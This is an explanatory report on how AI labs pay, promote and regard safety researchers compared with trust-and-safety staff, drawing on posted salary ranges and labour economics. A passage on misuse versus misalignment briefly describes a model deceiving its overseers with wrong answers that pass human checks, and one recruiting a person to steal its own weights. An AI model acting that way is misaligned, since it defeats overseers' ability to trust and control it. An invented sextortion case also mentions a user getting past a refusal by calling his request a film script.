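# Pay, Prestige and Career Ladders of Safety Researchers and Trust-and-Safety Staff at AI Labs

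## Who are the safety researchers and the trust-and-safety staff at an AI lab?

An AI lab is a company that trains large AI models and, in most cases, sells access to them. The best-known labs include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and Google DeepMind. Such labs employ two groups to keep their models from doing harm. Safety researchers are scientists and engineers who study how models behave and how to make them safer, usually by running experiments on them. Trust-and-safety (T&S) staff write the rules for using a product, look for users who break them, and act when they find one.

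Safety research grew out of machine learning and academic science, while trust and safety grew out of online marketplaces and social media. At an AI lab, staff in both fields work on the same models for the same stated purpose. This raises the questions of whether the lab pays, promotes and respects them equally, and whether unequal treatment matters for safety.

T&S includes several jobs. Policy staff write the usage rules. Companies often use "policy" for lobbying governments too, but that is a separate job. Operations staff review suspicious activity, investigate accounts and run the enforcement process. Some writers use "T&S" only for enforcement. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), for example, defines it as detecting and responding to abuse, and has separate policy and legal teams write the rules. The wider sense is more useful here because at Anthropic both kinds of staff belong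 to one organization, Safeguards.

### The researcher's job and the analyst's job

In its job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment*, OpenAI looks for someone who can turn a vague question about a model's behavior into an experiment. (Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend.) The researcher forms a hypothesis, builds an evaluation (a test that measures some aspect of the model's behavior), runs the experiment and decides what the evidence supports. The listed projects include measuring how alignment changes as developers use more computing power and data, and finding ways for people to supervise models on complex work.

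A safety researcher might suspect, for instance, that a model agrees with users who are confidently wrong. She writes a few hundred questions in which the user states a false belief, counts how often the model agrees, changes the training and counts again. She ends up with a measurement of the behavior and an argument about what caused it, without having dealt with any particular user.

Anthropic's *Safeguards Analyst, Human Exploitation & Abuse* describes a job that deals mostly with particular users, those who try to use Claude for human trafficking, sextortion, harassment or sharing intimate images without consent. The analyst helps engineers tune classifiers, automated filters that estimate whether text breaks a rule. The analyst also reviews what the filters flag, searches large datasets for signs of organized abuse, and stays in contact with hotlines and charities so that cases of real-world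 harm can reach someone able to help. Anthropic warns applicants that they may see sexual, violent or disturbing material and will share on-call duty.

The operations team in OpenAI's *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* handles urgent cases around the clock, with rotating shifts that include nights, weekends and holidays. In Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026), the analyst manages review queues, checks the quality of decisions and trains "review partners", which suggests that people outside the company do some of the initial review.

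The two occupations share some tools. Anthropic's analyst maintains evaluation datasets, and OpenAI's researcher builds evaluations. But the analyst mainly needs to know whether a filter catches the abuse it should, which informs decisions about currently active accounts. The researcher usually wants a finding that holds for the model in general, and perhaps for the next model.

### One case, from the first flag to the ban

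An invented case shows how the jobs fit together. A man asks a chatbot to write messages to a sixteen-year-old girl, threatening to send intimate pictures of her to her classmates unless she pays him. This is sextortion, or blackmail with sexual images. The steps below combine what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their processes, so they may not match either company's process exactly.

Policy staff wrote the rule the man is breaking long before he opened his account. Anthropic's version, in its *Child safety guidance for developers*, prohibits using its products to facilitate the sextortion of a minor. Policy staff also decide how the rule applies in unclear cases. If the girl pastes the man's threats into the same chatbot and asks what she should do, her conversation will contain much the same words as his, and a crude rule would flag both. The person hired through Anthropic's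 *Policy Design Manager, Age-Appropriate Design* listing drafts policies, clarifies the guidelines that enforcement staff follow, and revises the rules when cases like hers arise.

The model refuses the man's first request, partly because of the work of the people who train it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes long discussions between Safeguards staff and the training teams about what Claude should and should not do. The man tries again, saying that he is writing a short film, and gets some of the text he wants.

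The engineer in Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards* builds systems that detect forbidden uses. These systems act on some cases automatically and put the rest on a dashboard for an analyst to check by hand. A classifier running alongside the conversation flags the film script. Anthropic says its systems can also add instructions mid-conversation to steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it from answering.

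An operations reviewer then opens the case. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which mostly concerns threats of violence, gives the fullest account of this stage. The reviewer reads the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time, because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without identifying the intent behind it. The reviewer may find a violation, escalate the case for closer review or dismiss it. Here the "film" contains a real girl's full name and the name of her school, so the reviewer escalates the case.

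An analyst searches for related activity, finds a second account that belongs to the same man, and bans both. OpenAI also tries to stop banned users from opening new accounts, and it lets people appeal. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists lesser penalties, including warnings and limits on sharing, but sextortion of a child is unlikely to end in a warning. Because the victim is a minor, operations staff also check whether they must report the case to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives such reports in the United States. At Anthropic, the child-safety analyst's job includes coordinating those reports. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to someone else.

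If the two accounts seemed to belong to a criminal ring, specialist investigators would probably take over. The team described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* tries to find out who is behind an operation, bans its accounts, and sometimes shares its findings with governments and the public.

Safety researchers get involved last. Anthropic expects its Safeguards engineers to pass patterns of abuse to research teams, who use them in training to make models harder to exploit. In this case, a researcher might write several hundred versions of the film-script excuse, measure how often the model complies, change the training and measure again. Unlike the analyst, she could do all of this without learning the girl's name.

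### Misuse and misalignment

The man in this story causes the harm, using the model as his tool. This is misuse, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Under the paper's definition, misalignment occurs when the system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. One example is a model that gives confident answers that survive human checking, although it has the information to tell that they are wrong. The paper uses "knowingly" very loosely, to cover even a bias the model picked up in training. Many people in the field use "misalignment" more broadly still, for any behavior that departs from what developers or users intended.

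Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment because the remedies differ. A lab can ban a user who misuses a model, but if the model deceives all its users, the lab has to change the model or put controls around it. This largely explains why each group of staff mostly deals with one kind of problem. Operations staff work on accounts, where misuse shows up, while alignment researchers work on the model, where misalignment would show up even if every user were honest.

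Misalignment and misuse can overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and Shah and colleagues count such a case as both. Safety researchers also spend a good deal of time on misuse, for example by training models to refuse harmful requests or testing whether a model could help with a serious attack. Anthropic announced a Safeguards Research Team that develops monitoring for both misuse and misalignment and works closely with the larger Safeguards organization. The recruiting post *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* describes Safeguards as focused on "present day and near future harms" and invites research scientists to apply.

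A department's name is a poor guide to which group a person belongs to. A research scientist in Safeguards who runs experiments on models is a safety researcher. The engineers who build the detection systems are harder to place, since they do trust-and-safety work but have the training and job market of software engineers. Any comparison of the two groups depends a good deal on which group includes these engineers.

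### From online marketplaces to AI labs

Trust and safety (T&S) is older than the AI labs. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), a study of social media governance, traces the term back to at least 1999, with the auction site eBay as an early adopter. On eBay, where strangers sent one another money, "trust" meant users' trust in each other and in the company, and "safety" meant keeping users safe, according to *Introduction to Trust & Safety* by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), founded in 2020. The early teams dealt with fraud, spam and phishing.

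Before the early 2000s almost no technology company had a trust-and-safety team, according to TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, and website owners often did any moderation themselves. Once Facebook, YouTube and Twitter were publishing posts from enormous numbers of people, someone had to decide what stayed up, so the companies built policy teams, moderation teams and automated detection. New laws added pressure, and in some companies trust and safety grew out of the legal department. Much of the reviewing went to contracted reviewers at outside firms, often in lower-wage countries. Blackwell cites a TSPA estimate of more than 100,000 trust-and-safety professionals worldwide.

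AI labs took over the trust-and-safety (T&S) function and, at first, its name. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) assigned enforcement to a "Trust and Safety Team". The company now calls the team Safeguards, although it still lists the department's jobs under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)". Some T&S staff also moved to AI labs from other companies. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, earlier built the T&S organization at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and also worked at Google, according to his RSA Conference speaker biography, *Jacob Klein*. He is only one example, but Anthropic also requires its exploitation analyst to have at least three years' experience in T&S, content moderation or a related field.

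### Pay, promotion and prestige

People who complain that a company treats one group as second-class may be talking about pay, promotion or prestige. Pay includes salary, bonuses and equity (a share in the company's ownership). Promotion is movement up a career ladder, the company's sequence of job levels for an occupation, with the criteria for reaching each level and the pay attached to it. Prestige is the respect and deference that colleagues and outsiders give to a person or a kind of work.

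Pay, prestige and rank can vary independently. A lab could pay an investigator very well but have no higher level to promote her to. It could promote another to manage forty people whom nobody consults before a product launch. A junior researcher whose salary is modest for the industry may find that senior staff read everything he writes. The difference matters in practice because a raise doesn't create a higher position, and a new job title doesn't oblige anyone to listen to the person who holds it.

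Pay is easier to observe than promotion or prestige, since labs print base salary ranges in many of their American job advertisements, though these ranges leave out equity and most bonuses. The advertisements contain only hints about promotion. Learning about prestige requires asking the people involved or watching who is listened to when they disagree.

No published study appears to have examined how safety researchers and T&S staff relate to each other inside AI labs. The closest research covers neighboring groups. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), based on interviews with people who do AI ethics work in industry, reports that T&S and AI ethics staff often have overlapping mandates and do similar work, and calls their relationship "underexamined". But AI ethics staff are a third group, and many of them review products for fairness rather than experiment on models. *How Generative AI Empowers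 Attackers and Defenders* (2026) also notes that many T&S roles resemble jobs in "responsible AI", another name for much the same field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps more than 6,000 papers and finds that AI safety and AI ethics are largely separate research communities with fragile links between them. Because it covers academic literature, it is weak evidence about how colleagues in one company treat each other.

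The rest of the evidence comes from job advertisements, the labs' descriptions of their own work, a few public disputes, and studies of other workplaces, mainly social media companies. An advertisement is good evidence of what a lab says it wants and what it offers to pay, but not of how the job turns out. The social media studies describe working life in more detail, but they are also few. Blackwell, who ran workshops with 33 content moderation practitioners from the technology industry and civil society, blames the shortage partly on the companies' strict nondisclosure agreements and on workers' fear of losing their jobs.

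## How large is the pay gap, and what explains it?

In job advertisements from 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic offer safety researchers roughly 1.4 to 2 times the base salary of trust-and-safety analysts, depending mostly on the analyst role. Pay also varies greatly by employer. Google DeepMind offers safety researchers less base pay than Anthropic offers the analysts who look for hackers.

These figures come from posted pay ranges. The gap between two jobs is the midpoint of one range divided by the midpoint of the other. OpenAI's range for an alignment researcher runs from $295,000 to $500,000, so its midpoint is $397,500. The midpoint isn't the average salary, which will be lower if a lab starts most people near the bottom of the range. Outsiders can't see where new hires land.

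### Posted salaries in 2026

OpenAI wants a PhD or equivalent research experience for the research job that pays $295,000–$500,000. The best-paid operations job with a reasonably narrow range is OpenAI's *Senior Operations Analyst, User Safety & Risk Operations*, at $252,000–$335,000. It calls for at least eight years' experience, and the analyst works out how to handle unfamiliar kinds of abuse and builds simple tools for others to use. The range overlaps the bottom of the research range, so a well-paid senior analyst could earn more than a newly hired researcher. OpenAI's job for an analyst who handles urgent cases on rotating shifts calls for five years' experience and pays $189,000–$210,000, so its highest salary is $85,000 below the lowest research salary.

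Anthropic's advertised pay ranges for alignment researchers and trust-and-safety analysts don't overlap. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* listed $350,000–$500,000 in March 2026, and *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) listed the same range at the end of June. Ten days later, *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) listed $285,000–$330,000 for reviewing accounts that may be using Claude for hacking, a job that requires knowing how attackers find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic offers less, $245,000–$285,000, for an analyst who works on trafficking and sextortion.

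Google's salaries are lower for both groups. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) offers $174,000–$253,000 to someone with three years' experience. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) Google's *Senior Strategist, Generative AI, Trust and Safety*, a job predicting how people will misuse AI and planning defenses, requires four years' experience and offers $110,000–$157,000. The more senior *Principal Analyst, Gen AI Trust and Safety* (2026) offers $171,000–$248,000.

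The last column of the table divides the researcher's midpoint at each lab by the midpoint for the job in that row.

| Lab | Job | Date | Base salary range | Midpoint | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Alignment researcher | Nov 2026 | $295,000–$500,000 | $397,500 | – |
| OpenAI | Senior operations analyst | Sept 2026 | $252,000–$335,000 | $293,500 | 1.35 |
| OpenAI | Safety response analyst | June 2026 | $189,000–$210,000 | $199,500 | 2.0 |
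| Anthropic | Alignment researcher | March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | $425,000 | – |
| Anthropic | Exploitation and abuse analyst | April 2026 | $245,000–$285,000 | $265,000 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic | Cyber enforcement analyst | July 2026 | $285,000–$330,000 | $307,500 | 1.4 |
| Google | DeepMind safety research engineer | Aug 2026 | $174,000–$253,000 | $213,500 | – |
| Google | Senior T&S strategist | March 2026 | $110,000–$157,000 | $133,500 | 1.6 |
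| Google | Principal T&S analyst | March 2026 | $171,000–$248,000 | $209,500 | 1.0 |

The last row shows a pay ratio of 1.0, but the principal analyst needs ten years' experience and the research engineer needs three. Some of the difference in pay may come from geography, because Google sets pay partly by location. It offers the research job in San Francisco, Mountain View and New York, and the T&S jobs in cities such as Austin, Seattle and Washington.

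Anthropic's midpoint base salary is about twice Google's for both researchers ($425,000 against $213,500) and analysts ($265,000 against $133,500). An analyst who moves from Google to Anthropic might therefore double her base salary, but the researcher midpoint is about 1.6 times the analyst midpoint at both companies. Comparing base salaries somewhat overstates Anthropic's advantage, because Google also pays a bonus, with a target of 15 percent for the research engineer role, and equity in publicly traded shares.

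Evidence from other labs is patchier. A job board listed a *Safety Operations Senior Analyst* position at xAI, which makes the Grok models, at $130,000. xAI has also offered $200,000–$350,000 for a machine-learning engineer in trust and safety and $180,000–$440,000 for safety engineering on its image and video generator. The midpoints of these two ranges are 2.1 and 2.4 times the analyst's salary. However, the advertisements are undated, and the engineers may do little research. Meta's *Research Engineer* position on its AI Trust team offers about $154,000–$217,000 before bonus and equity, which is closer to Google's pay for safety research than to Anthropic's.

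### What the posted ranges leave out

Labs publish these numbers largely because California law requires it. Since January 2023, employers with at least fifteen workers have had to include a pay scale in job advertisements, meaning the salary or hourly wage they reasonably expect to pay. An amendment that took effect in January 2026 specifies that this must be a good-faith estimate of pay upon hire. The law doesn't require employers to disclose equity or discretionary bonuses, and the posted pay scales don't show what current employees earn after several years of raises.

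Equity is the most serious omission. Anthropic's April 2024 advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* described equity as "a major component" of total pay but gave no amount. OpenAI offers equity to all the staff in the table, also without amounts. If, hypothetically, an Anthropic researcher received equity worth $400,000 a year and an exploitation analyst received $100,000, their total pay at the midpoints of their salary ranges would be $825,000 and $365,000, and the ratio would rise from 1.6 to about 2.3. If each received equity equal to salary, the ratio would stay at 1.6. The gap in total pay is probably wider than the gap in salary, because companies tend to use equity to compete for researchers, but the advertisements don't give enough information to calculate it.

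Differences in seniority also make the pay gap hard to measure. OpenAI's senior analyst has at least eight years of work experience, while a researcher may come straight from a PhD. Counting the PhD as five or six years of experience makes the two look more alike, while counting only paid employment makes the gap look worse. Anthropic says in several of its 2026 advertisements that the years of experience required depend on the job's internal level, but it doesn't state the level. Comparing a mid-level researcher with a junior analyst would exaggerate the gap between occupations, and a reader of the advertisements can't tell when this is happening.

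Some ranges are so wide that they must cover several levels. OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator* (2026), a child-safety position, offers $158,400–$425,000. The investigator tracks people who use OpenAI's products to exploit children, prepares cases for legal review and sometimes presents the findings to police or governments. The top of this range is $90,000 above the senior operations analyst's maximum and well inside the research range, so an experienced investigator may out-earn many safety researchers, an exception to the general pattern. But the bottom is lower than the rotating-shift analyst's minimum, and OpenAI doesn't publish how many investigators it pays near either end.

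Job boards add errors of their own. Fast AI Jobs, which reposted Anthropic's June advertisement for alignment researchers, put "$350,000 – $350,000" at the top of the page, although Anthropic's text further down gave $350,000–$500,000. Two boards also gave different ranges for a 2025 Anthropic job, *Analyst, Safeguards (Cyber Harms)*. Built In listed $220,000–$255,000, while the board of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, listed $170,000–$325,000 for the same title. The second range might include extra levels, or someone might have copied it from an earlier version of the advertisement.

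Websites that collect salaries from employees could in principle supply the missing equity data. They work well for software engineers at large companies, thousands of whom report their pay. But a single lab may have only a few dozen people in a given T&S job, and if five of them report their pay, one senior person can shift the average a lot. People also choose their own job titles on these sites, so "safety analyst" could refer to very different jobs.

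None of these problems is likely to reverse the gap at OpenAI or Anthropic. They do make the second digit of every ratio unreliable.

### Is the gap narrowing?

In April 2025, Anthropic's *Safeguards Policy Analyst* offered $170,000–$200,000 for work on election interference, influence operations and fraud. In July 2026, its *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* offered $285,000–$330,000 for work on much the same subjects. The midpoint rose by 66 percent in fifteen months, even though the earlier analyst also had to take charge of some of the policies.

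Pay for child-safety analysts rose less. Anthropic's *Safeguards Analyst, User Well-being*, whose first task was to expand child-safety enforcement, offered $170,000–$200,000 in June 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic was offering its child-safety analyst $245,000–$285,000, or 43 percent more at the midpoint. These two jobs match less closely, however. The newer one includes training outside reviewers and checking their work, and Anthropic expects the analyst to have managed review operations, so some of the increase may reflect the job's greater responsibilities.

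A researcher's salary from the same date is hard to find because Anthropic kept changing the range it advertised for nearly the same job. It advertised the alignment position at $280,000–$690,000 in March 2025. By August the range was $315,000–$340,000, which was still on Anthropic's website in January 2026, and by March 2026 it was $350,000–$500,000. The example projects and requirements stayed almost word for word the same throughout. The midpoint of the range fell by about a third between March and August 2025, most likely because Anthropic changed how many levels of seniority a single advertisement covered, rather than because researchers' market value fell.

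The next table compares each analyst's pay with that of an alignment researcher at the time. It uses the August 2025 range as the starting point because it is closest in date to the June analyst listing and the cyber listing, which Built In took down that August.

| Anthropic analyst | 2025 range | July 2026 range | Rise in midpoint | Ratio in 2025 | Ratio in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity (Anthropic, Anthropic) | $170,000–$200,000 | $285,000–$330,000 | 66% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
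| Child safety (Anthropic, Anthropic) | $170,000–$200,000 | $245,000–$285,000 | 43% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Cyber (Anthropic, Anthropic) | $220,000–$255,000 | $285,000–$330,000 | 29% | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The researcher's midpoint rose 30 percent over the same period, from $327,500 to $425,000. Midpoints rose much faster than that for integrity analysts, somewhat faster for child-safety analysts, and at about the same rate for cyber analysts. The dollar gap between the child-safety analyst's midpoint and the researcher's still widened, from $142,500 in 2025 to $160,000 in 2026.

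The gap appears to narrow dramatically if the comparison starts from the March 2025 range instead, with the ratio for the two lower-paid analysts falling from 2.6. Much of that fall occurs because the $690,000 maximum disappears. The bottom of each range is a more reliable comparison, because adding senior levels to an advertisement doesn't change it. In 2025 the lowest research salary was 1.65 times the child-safety analyst's lowest salary using the March range, or 1.85 times using the August range. In 2026 it was 1.43 times. The cyber analyst's lowest salary also rose slightly relative to the lowest research salary.

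The gap at Anthropic has probably narrowed in percentage terms, most clearly for people at the bottom of their pay ranges. It is unclear which way the gap moved for senior staff, because the top of the research range fell from $690,000 to $340,000 and then rose to $500,000. This evidence comes from fewer than ten job advertisements at one company, so it can't show whether the gap changed in the same way at OpenAI or Google.

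### What contracted reviewers earn

The lab employees in these comparisons are well paid by almost any standard. The people who do much of the initial reviewing often work for other firms, and the pay gap between them and lab employees is far larger than the gap between analysts and researchers.

The best-known early figures come from social media. In *The Trauma Floor*, an investigation for The Verge, Casey Newton (2019) found that the outsourcing firm Cognizant paid its Facebook moderators in Phoenix $28,800 a year. The average Facebook employee received $240,000 in total pay, more than eight times as much.

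In the most widely reported case, OpenAI hired the outsourcing firm Sama in 2021 to label descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and other disturbing material, which OpenAI needed to train a filter to recognize such text. Billy Perrigo (2023), in the Time magazine investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic*, reported that the workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama ended the contract early, in 2022, so these wages don't show what OpenAI's contractors earn now.

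In September 2025 The Guardian reported that pay for people who rated and moderated the output of Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour, or $21 for specialists. The lower rate comes to about $33,000 for a full-time year. The midpoint for Google's T&S strategist is four times that, and the midpoint for the DeepMind research engineer is more than six times. The jobs require different skills, and many of the raters were checking the quality of answers rather than looking for abuse. Still, both gaps are much larger than the one between Google's research engineers and its strategists, where the ratio is 1.6.

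Labs still use contracted reviewers in 2026. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls & Identity* (2026) is an advertisement for an analyst who will run a queue of cases "alongside contractor support", write the contractors' instructions and check their decisions. OpenAI prefers senior operations analysts who have worked with vendors. Neither lab lists the contractors' wages in these advertisements, and neither has to, because another company employs them. In a country without a pay-transparency law, there may be no public record of a reviewer's pay.

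### Rival offers and scarce skills

The simplest explanation for the gap is that employers have to pay enough to keep their staff, and safety researchers get better offers from other employers than trust-and-safety staff do. Anthropic looks for alignment researchers with experience of large language models, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and complicated shared code, all of which are also useful for making models more capable. A safety researcher who wants higher pay can therefore apply to nearly every team at every lab.

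*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* describes a 2025 hiring campaign in which, according to a Meta executive, the company offered some recruits $100 million in total pay. It also counts at least sixteen scientists and engineers who joined Meta from Anthropic and other companies. Few if any of the largest offers can have gone to safety researchers, but a lab that loses machine-learning experts to Meta has to raise pay for its remaining experts, including those who work on safety.

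If this explanation is right, pay should depend on how much rich companies want a person's skills, whatever their department. Anthropic's Safeguards engineers are a good test because they do T&S work but could take software jobs elsewhere. Anthropic has offered them $320,000–$485,000. The midpoint, $402,500, is only about 5 percent below the midpoint for alignment research and 1.5 times the midpoint for an exploitation analyst in the same organization. Most of the gap between alignment and T&S therefore also exists within T&S, between the people who build the filters and the people who review what the filters catch.

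A second test is Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations* role, which is close to research. The analyst runs evaluations on new models before launch, interprets the results and arranges for new evaluations. Anthropic wants someone with a background in T&S or similar operations who is eager to learn technical tools but need not be an engineer. The salary is $230,000–$270,000, lower than for the trafficking and sextortion analyst. Evidently, working on evaluations doesn't earn someone a researcher's salary if they lack a researcher's technical background.

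Formal education explains less of the gap. OpenAI asks its alignment researchers for a PhD or the equivalent, but Anthropic requires only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience for both alignment researchers and analysts.

One weakness of this explanation is that it can be made to fit almost any salary after the fact. Anthropic offers its identity analyst the same $285,000–$330,000 as its cyber analyst. One could say that banks compete for people who can verify customers' identities, just as security firms compete for people who understand malware. One could also say that child-safety specialists are rare but have fewer wealthy employers to choose from. Both explanations are plausible, but testing them would require data on the offers candidates received, which only the candidates and the companies know.

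### Should unpleasant work pay more?

Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that disagreeable work has to pay more than pleasant work, or people won't do it. Economists call the extra pay a compensating differential. Looking at child abuse material is among the most disagreeable kinds of office work, and night shifts are unpleasant too. On this theory, T&S analysts should earn more than people with equally valuable skills who run experiments.

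Researchers and analysts differ in many other ways, so comparing two analyst jobs is a fairer test. Anthropic advertised several analyst jobs within four days in July 2026. It warned applicants for the child-safety job that they would "regularly be exposed" to sexual content involving minors, and offered $245,000–$285,000. For the identity job, which carried no such warning, it offered $285,000–$330,000. At the midpoint, the analyst with the more disturbing work gets about 14 percent less.

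OpenAI has a similar pair of jobs, both requiring at least five years' experience. *Trust & Safety Operations Analyst, Ads* (2026) offers $189,000–$280,000 and mentions no night shifts or disturbing material. The safety response analyst job pays up to $210,000, and the analyst works nights and holidays and may see violent and sexual content.

These comparisons are consistent with Smith's claim, which was about jobs that are otherwise equal. OpenAI may regard the advertising job as more senior, and the child-safety salary might be even lower without the disturbing content. Any premium for that content is too small to offset the factors that lower child-safety pay. It could be small because enough applicants care about protecting children to take the job without one.

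### The care-work argument

Sociologists and economists have long observed that jobs looking after others, such as childcare and teaching, pay less than their requirements would suggest. In *Wages of Virtue* (2002), Paula England, Michelle Budig and Nancy Folbre followed American workers over time and found that people in caring occupations earned roughly 5 to 10 percent less than otherwise similar people in other work.

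Researchers have proposed several reasons for the gap. Employers may undervalue skills they associate with women. People who find a job meaningful may accept less money for it. Those who benefit most from care, such as children, often can't pay for it, so employers capture little of its value.

Much of this fits trust-and-safety work at an AI lab. A child-safety analyst protects children who are mostly not customers. An advertising analyst also protects people, but as part of a business that brings in money. If care work lowers pay, analysts who deal with victims should earn less than equally skilled analysts who deal with accounts, advertisers or identity checks. The pairs at Anthropic and OpenAI are both consistent with this.

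The pay range for OpenAI's child-safety investigator extends to $425,000, though the job deals with the same victims as Anthropic's child-safety analyst. This does not fit the idea that care work is paid less. Technical investigation may be valuable enough to outweigh any pay penalty for care work, or OpenAI may reserve the top of the range for a handful of people.

In January 2026, Anthropic was offering $315,000–$340,000 for a biology research position, the same range as for alignment research. This also counts against the idea that meaningful work pays less. Many safety researchers believe they are helping to prevent a catastrophe, so by that reasoning they should earn less than researchers with similar skills and a less urgent mission. A motive to do good may lower pay only when the person has few other offers.

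The gender part of the argument is the hardest to check because it requires the proportion of women in each job and pay by level, and the labs' advertisements include neither. A 5 to 10 percent penalty like the one England, Budig and Folbre found could account for much of the pay difference between two analysts at Anthropic, but it is far too small to explain why a researcher's pay midpoint is 60 percent higher than an exploitation analyst's.

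### Status as a cause of pay

Finally, a lab may value researchers more than enforcement staff. Executives who came up through research might set generous salaries for the work they admire and treat enforcement as something any competent person could do. The status gap between the two groups would then be a cause of the pay gap.

Adam Smith thought that honor was part of the reward for respected work, so employers could pay less for it. If safety research is more prestigious than trust-and-safety work, its prestige should hold its salary down a little. The labs' job advertisements show no sign of this, although competition from other labs could easily hide the effect.

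If status explains the gap, the gap should remain between people with the same skills and outside offers. The closest available comparison is between Anthropic's Safeguards engineers and its alignment researchers, whose pay midpoints differ by only about 5 percent. This is fairly good evidence that being in a T&S department doesn't by itself lower an engineer's pay much. It doesn't show whether Anthropic underpays operations work as an occupation, since no researcher with operations skills is available for comparison.

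The 66 percent rise for integrity analysts is also hard to reconcile with a fixed ranking of occupations. Either their status rose sharply in fifteen months, or Anthropic was responding to something else, such as competition from other employers, a shortage of good applicants or a decision to hire more senior people.

Status and scarcity can still reinforce each other. If companies admire machine-learning skills, more of them will bid for people with those skills, and the bidding will look like ordinary market competition. Job advertisements don't distinguish the two effects, but a lab could do so by checking whether it pays an analyst and an engineer at the same internal level equally when both have had the same outside offer, and whether a researcher who transfers to enforcement keeps her salary at the next review.

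## How do the two career ladders differ?

A posted salary range covers only starting pay. Pay ten years later depends largely on promotion, which depends on what a researcher or analyst can show for her work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't appear to publish their promotion criteria for either occupation, so outsiders can't compare the two ladders directly, only the evidence each group can offer. A safety researcher can often point to a paper with her name on it. An analyst may have less to show, because her best work may be handling a confidential case or preventing a crime.

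### How a ladder works

On a research ladder, a junior researcher might run experiments that a colleague designed, while a senior researcher chooses the questions and someone two levels higher sets the direction for several teams. Technology companies usually split the upper part of the ladder into a management track, for people who hire and supervise others, and an individual track, for people who keep doing the work themselves on larger or harder problems.

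Managers typically review their staff once or twice a year and then meet to compare ratings. This step, called calibration, keeps a generous manager's team from automatically outranking a strict manager's. Promotion is often a separate decision, and the employee or her manager writes the case for it.

The software company GitLab publishes its internal handbook online, which provides an example of promotion criteria. Under GitLab's *Promotions and Transfers*, employees should already be working consistently at the next level before they are eligible for promotion. This favors people whose managers give them harder work. An analyst who spends the year on a review queue may be ready for a bigger job but have no way to prove it. GitLab's *Promotion Document Style Guide* also recommends numbers over general praise, partly so that reviewers can compare cases, and this helps people whose work produces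 good numbers.

### What the labs disclose

Anthropic reviews performance twice a year and has internal job levels, calibration and promotion criteria, according to its job advertisement for a *Performance and Talent Program Manager*, who will run and revise this system. The advertisement doesn't list the levels or the criteria.

OpenAI was still building its system in 2025. It advertised for a *Senior Manager, Talent Programs*, its first dedicated leader for this work, to define the responsibilities and skills for each level, manage promotions and help people move between teams. Again, the definitions aren't public. OpenAI has also advertised for a specialist to design pay and job structures for its sales organization. No equivalent advertisement for T&S has turned up, though an existing employee could be doing that work.

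Since May 2022, Google has rated employees once a year and promoted them twice a year. In March 2023, it told staff in an email seen by CNBC that managers would nominate people for promotion, and that workers in technical roles could also nominate themselves within a three-day window. CNBC's report, carried by NECN, describes L6 as Google's first senior level, where people typically have about a decade of experience.

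Self-nomination let a research engineer put her own case forward when her manager was new, distracted or unimpressed. The report doesn't specify whether Google counted T&S analysts as technical or whether DeepMind followed the same process, and the rules may have changed since 2023. Still, the self-nomination rule is the clearest sign of a formal difference between technical and non-technical ladders at any of the three companies.

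Judging by job titles, Google's T&S ladder goes quite high, and analysts don't necessarily have to become managers to advance. Google has advertised for a Senior Principal Analyst on the individual track and an Engineering Analyst Manager on the management track. An Associate Principal Analyst leads projects across departments, deals with executives and is the person colleagues consult about a subject such as doxxing (publishing someone's private details). No public information shows how many analysts reach these posts or how long it takes.

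Titles are also hard to compare between companies. The payments company Square, which publishes its engineering ladder, warns that readers probably can't compare its level numbers or titles accurately with other companies'. A "senior analyst" at OpenAI could rank above or below a "principal analyst" at Google.

### Member of Technical Staff

In July 2025, Anthropic's careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, stated that all research and engineering hires shared the title "Member of Technical Staff". Anthropic gave this as evidence that the boundary between research and engineering had dissolved. It added that engineers would have as much input into the company's direction as anyone else, and that all its papers had engineers among their authors. An engineer could therefore move into research without changing her title.

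The statement covered only research and engineering hires. Job titles in Anthropic's Safeguards advertisements, such as "Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety", identify the employee's function and often the kind of harm she works on. These titles are more informative, but they also place her in one occupation. According to the same page, visas for operations roles were especially hard to support, so some foreign candidates may have had trouble getting onto the ladder at all.

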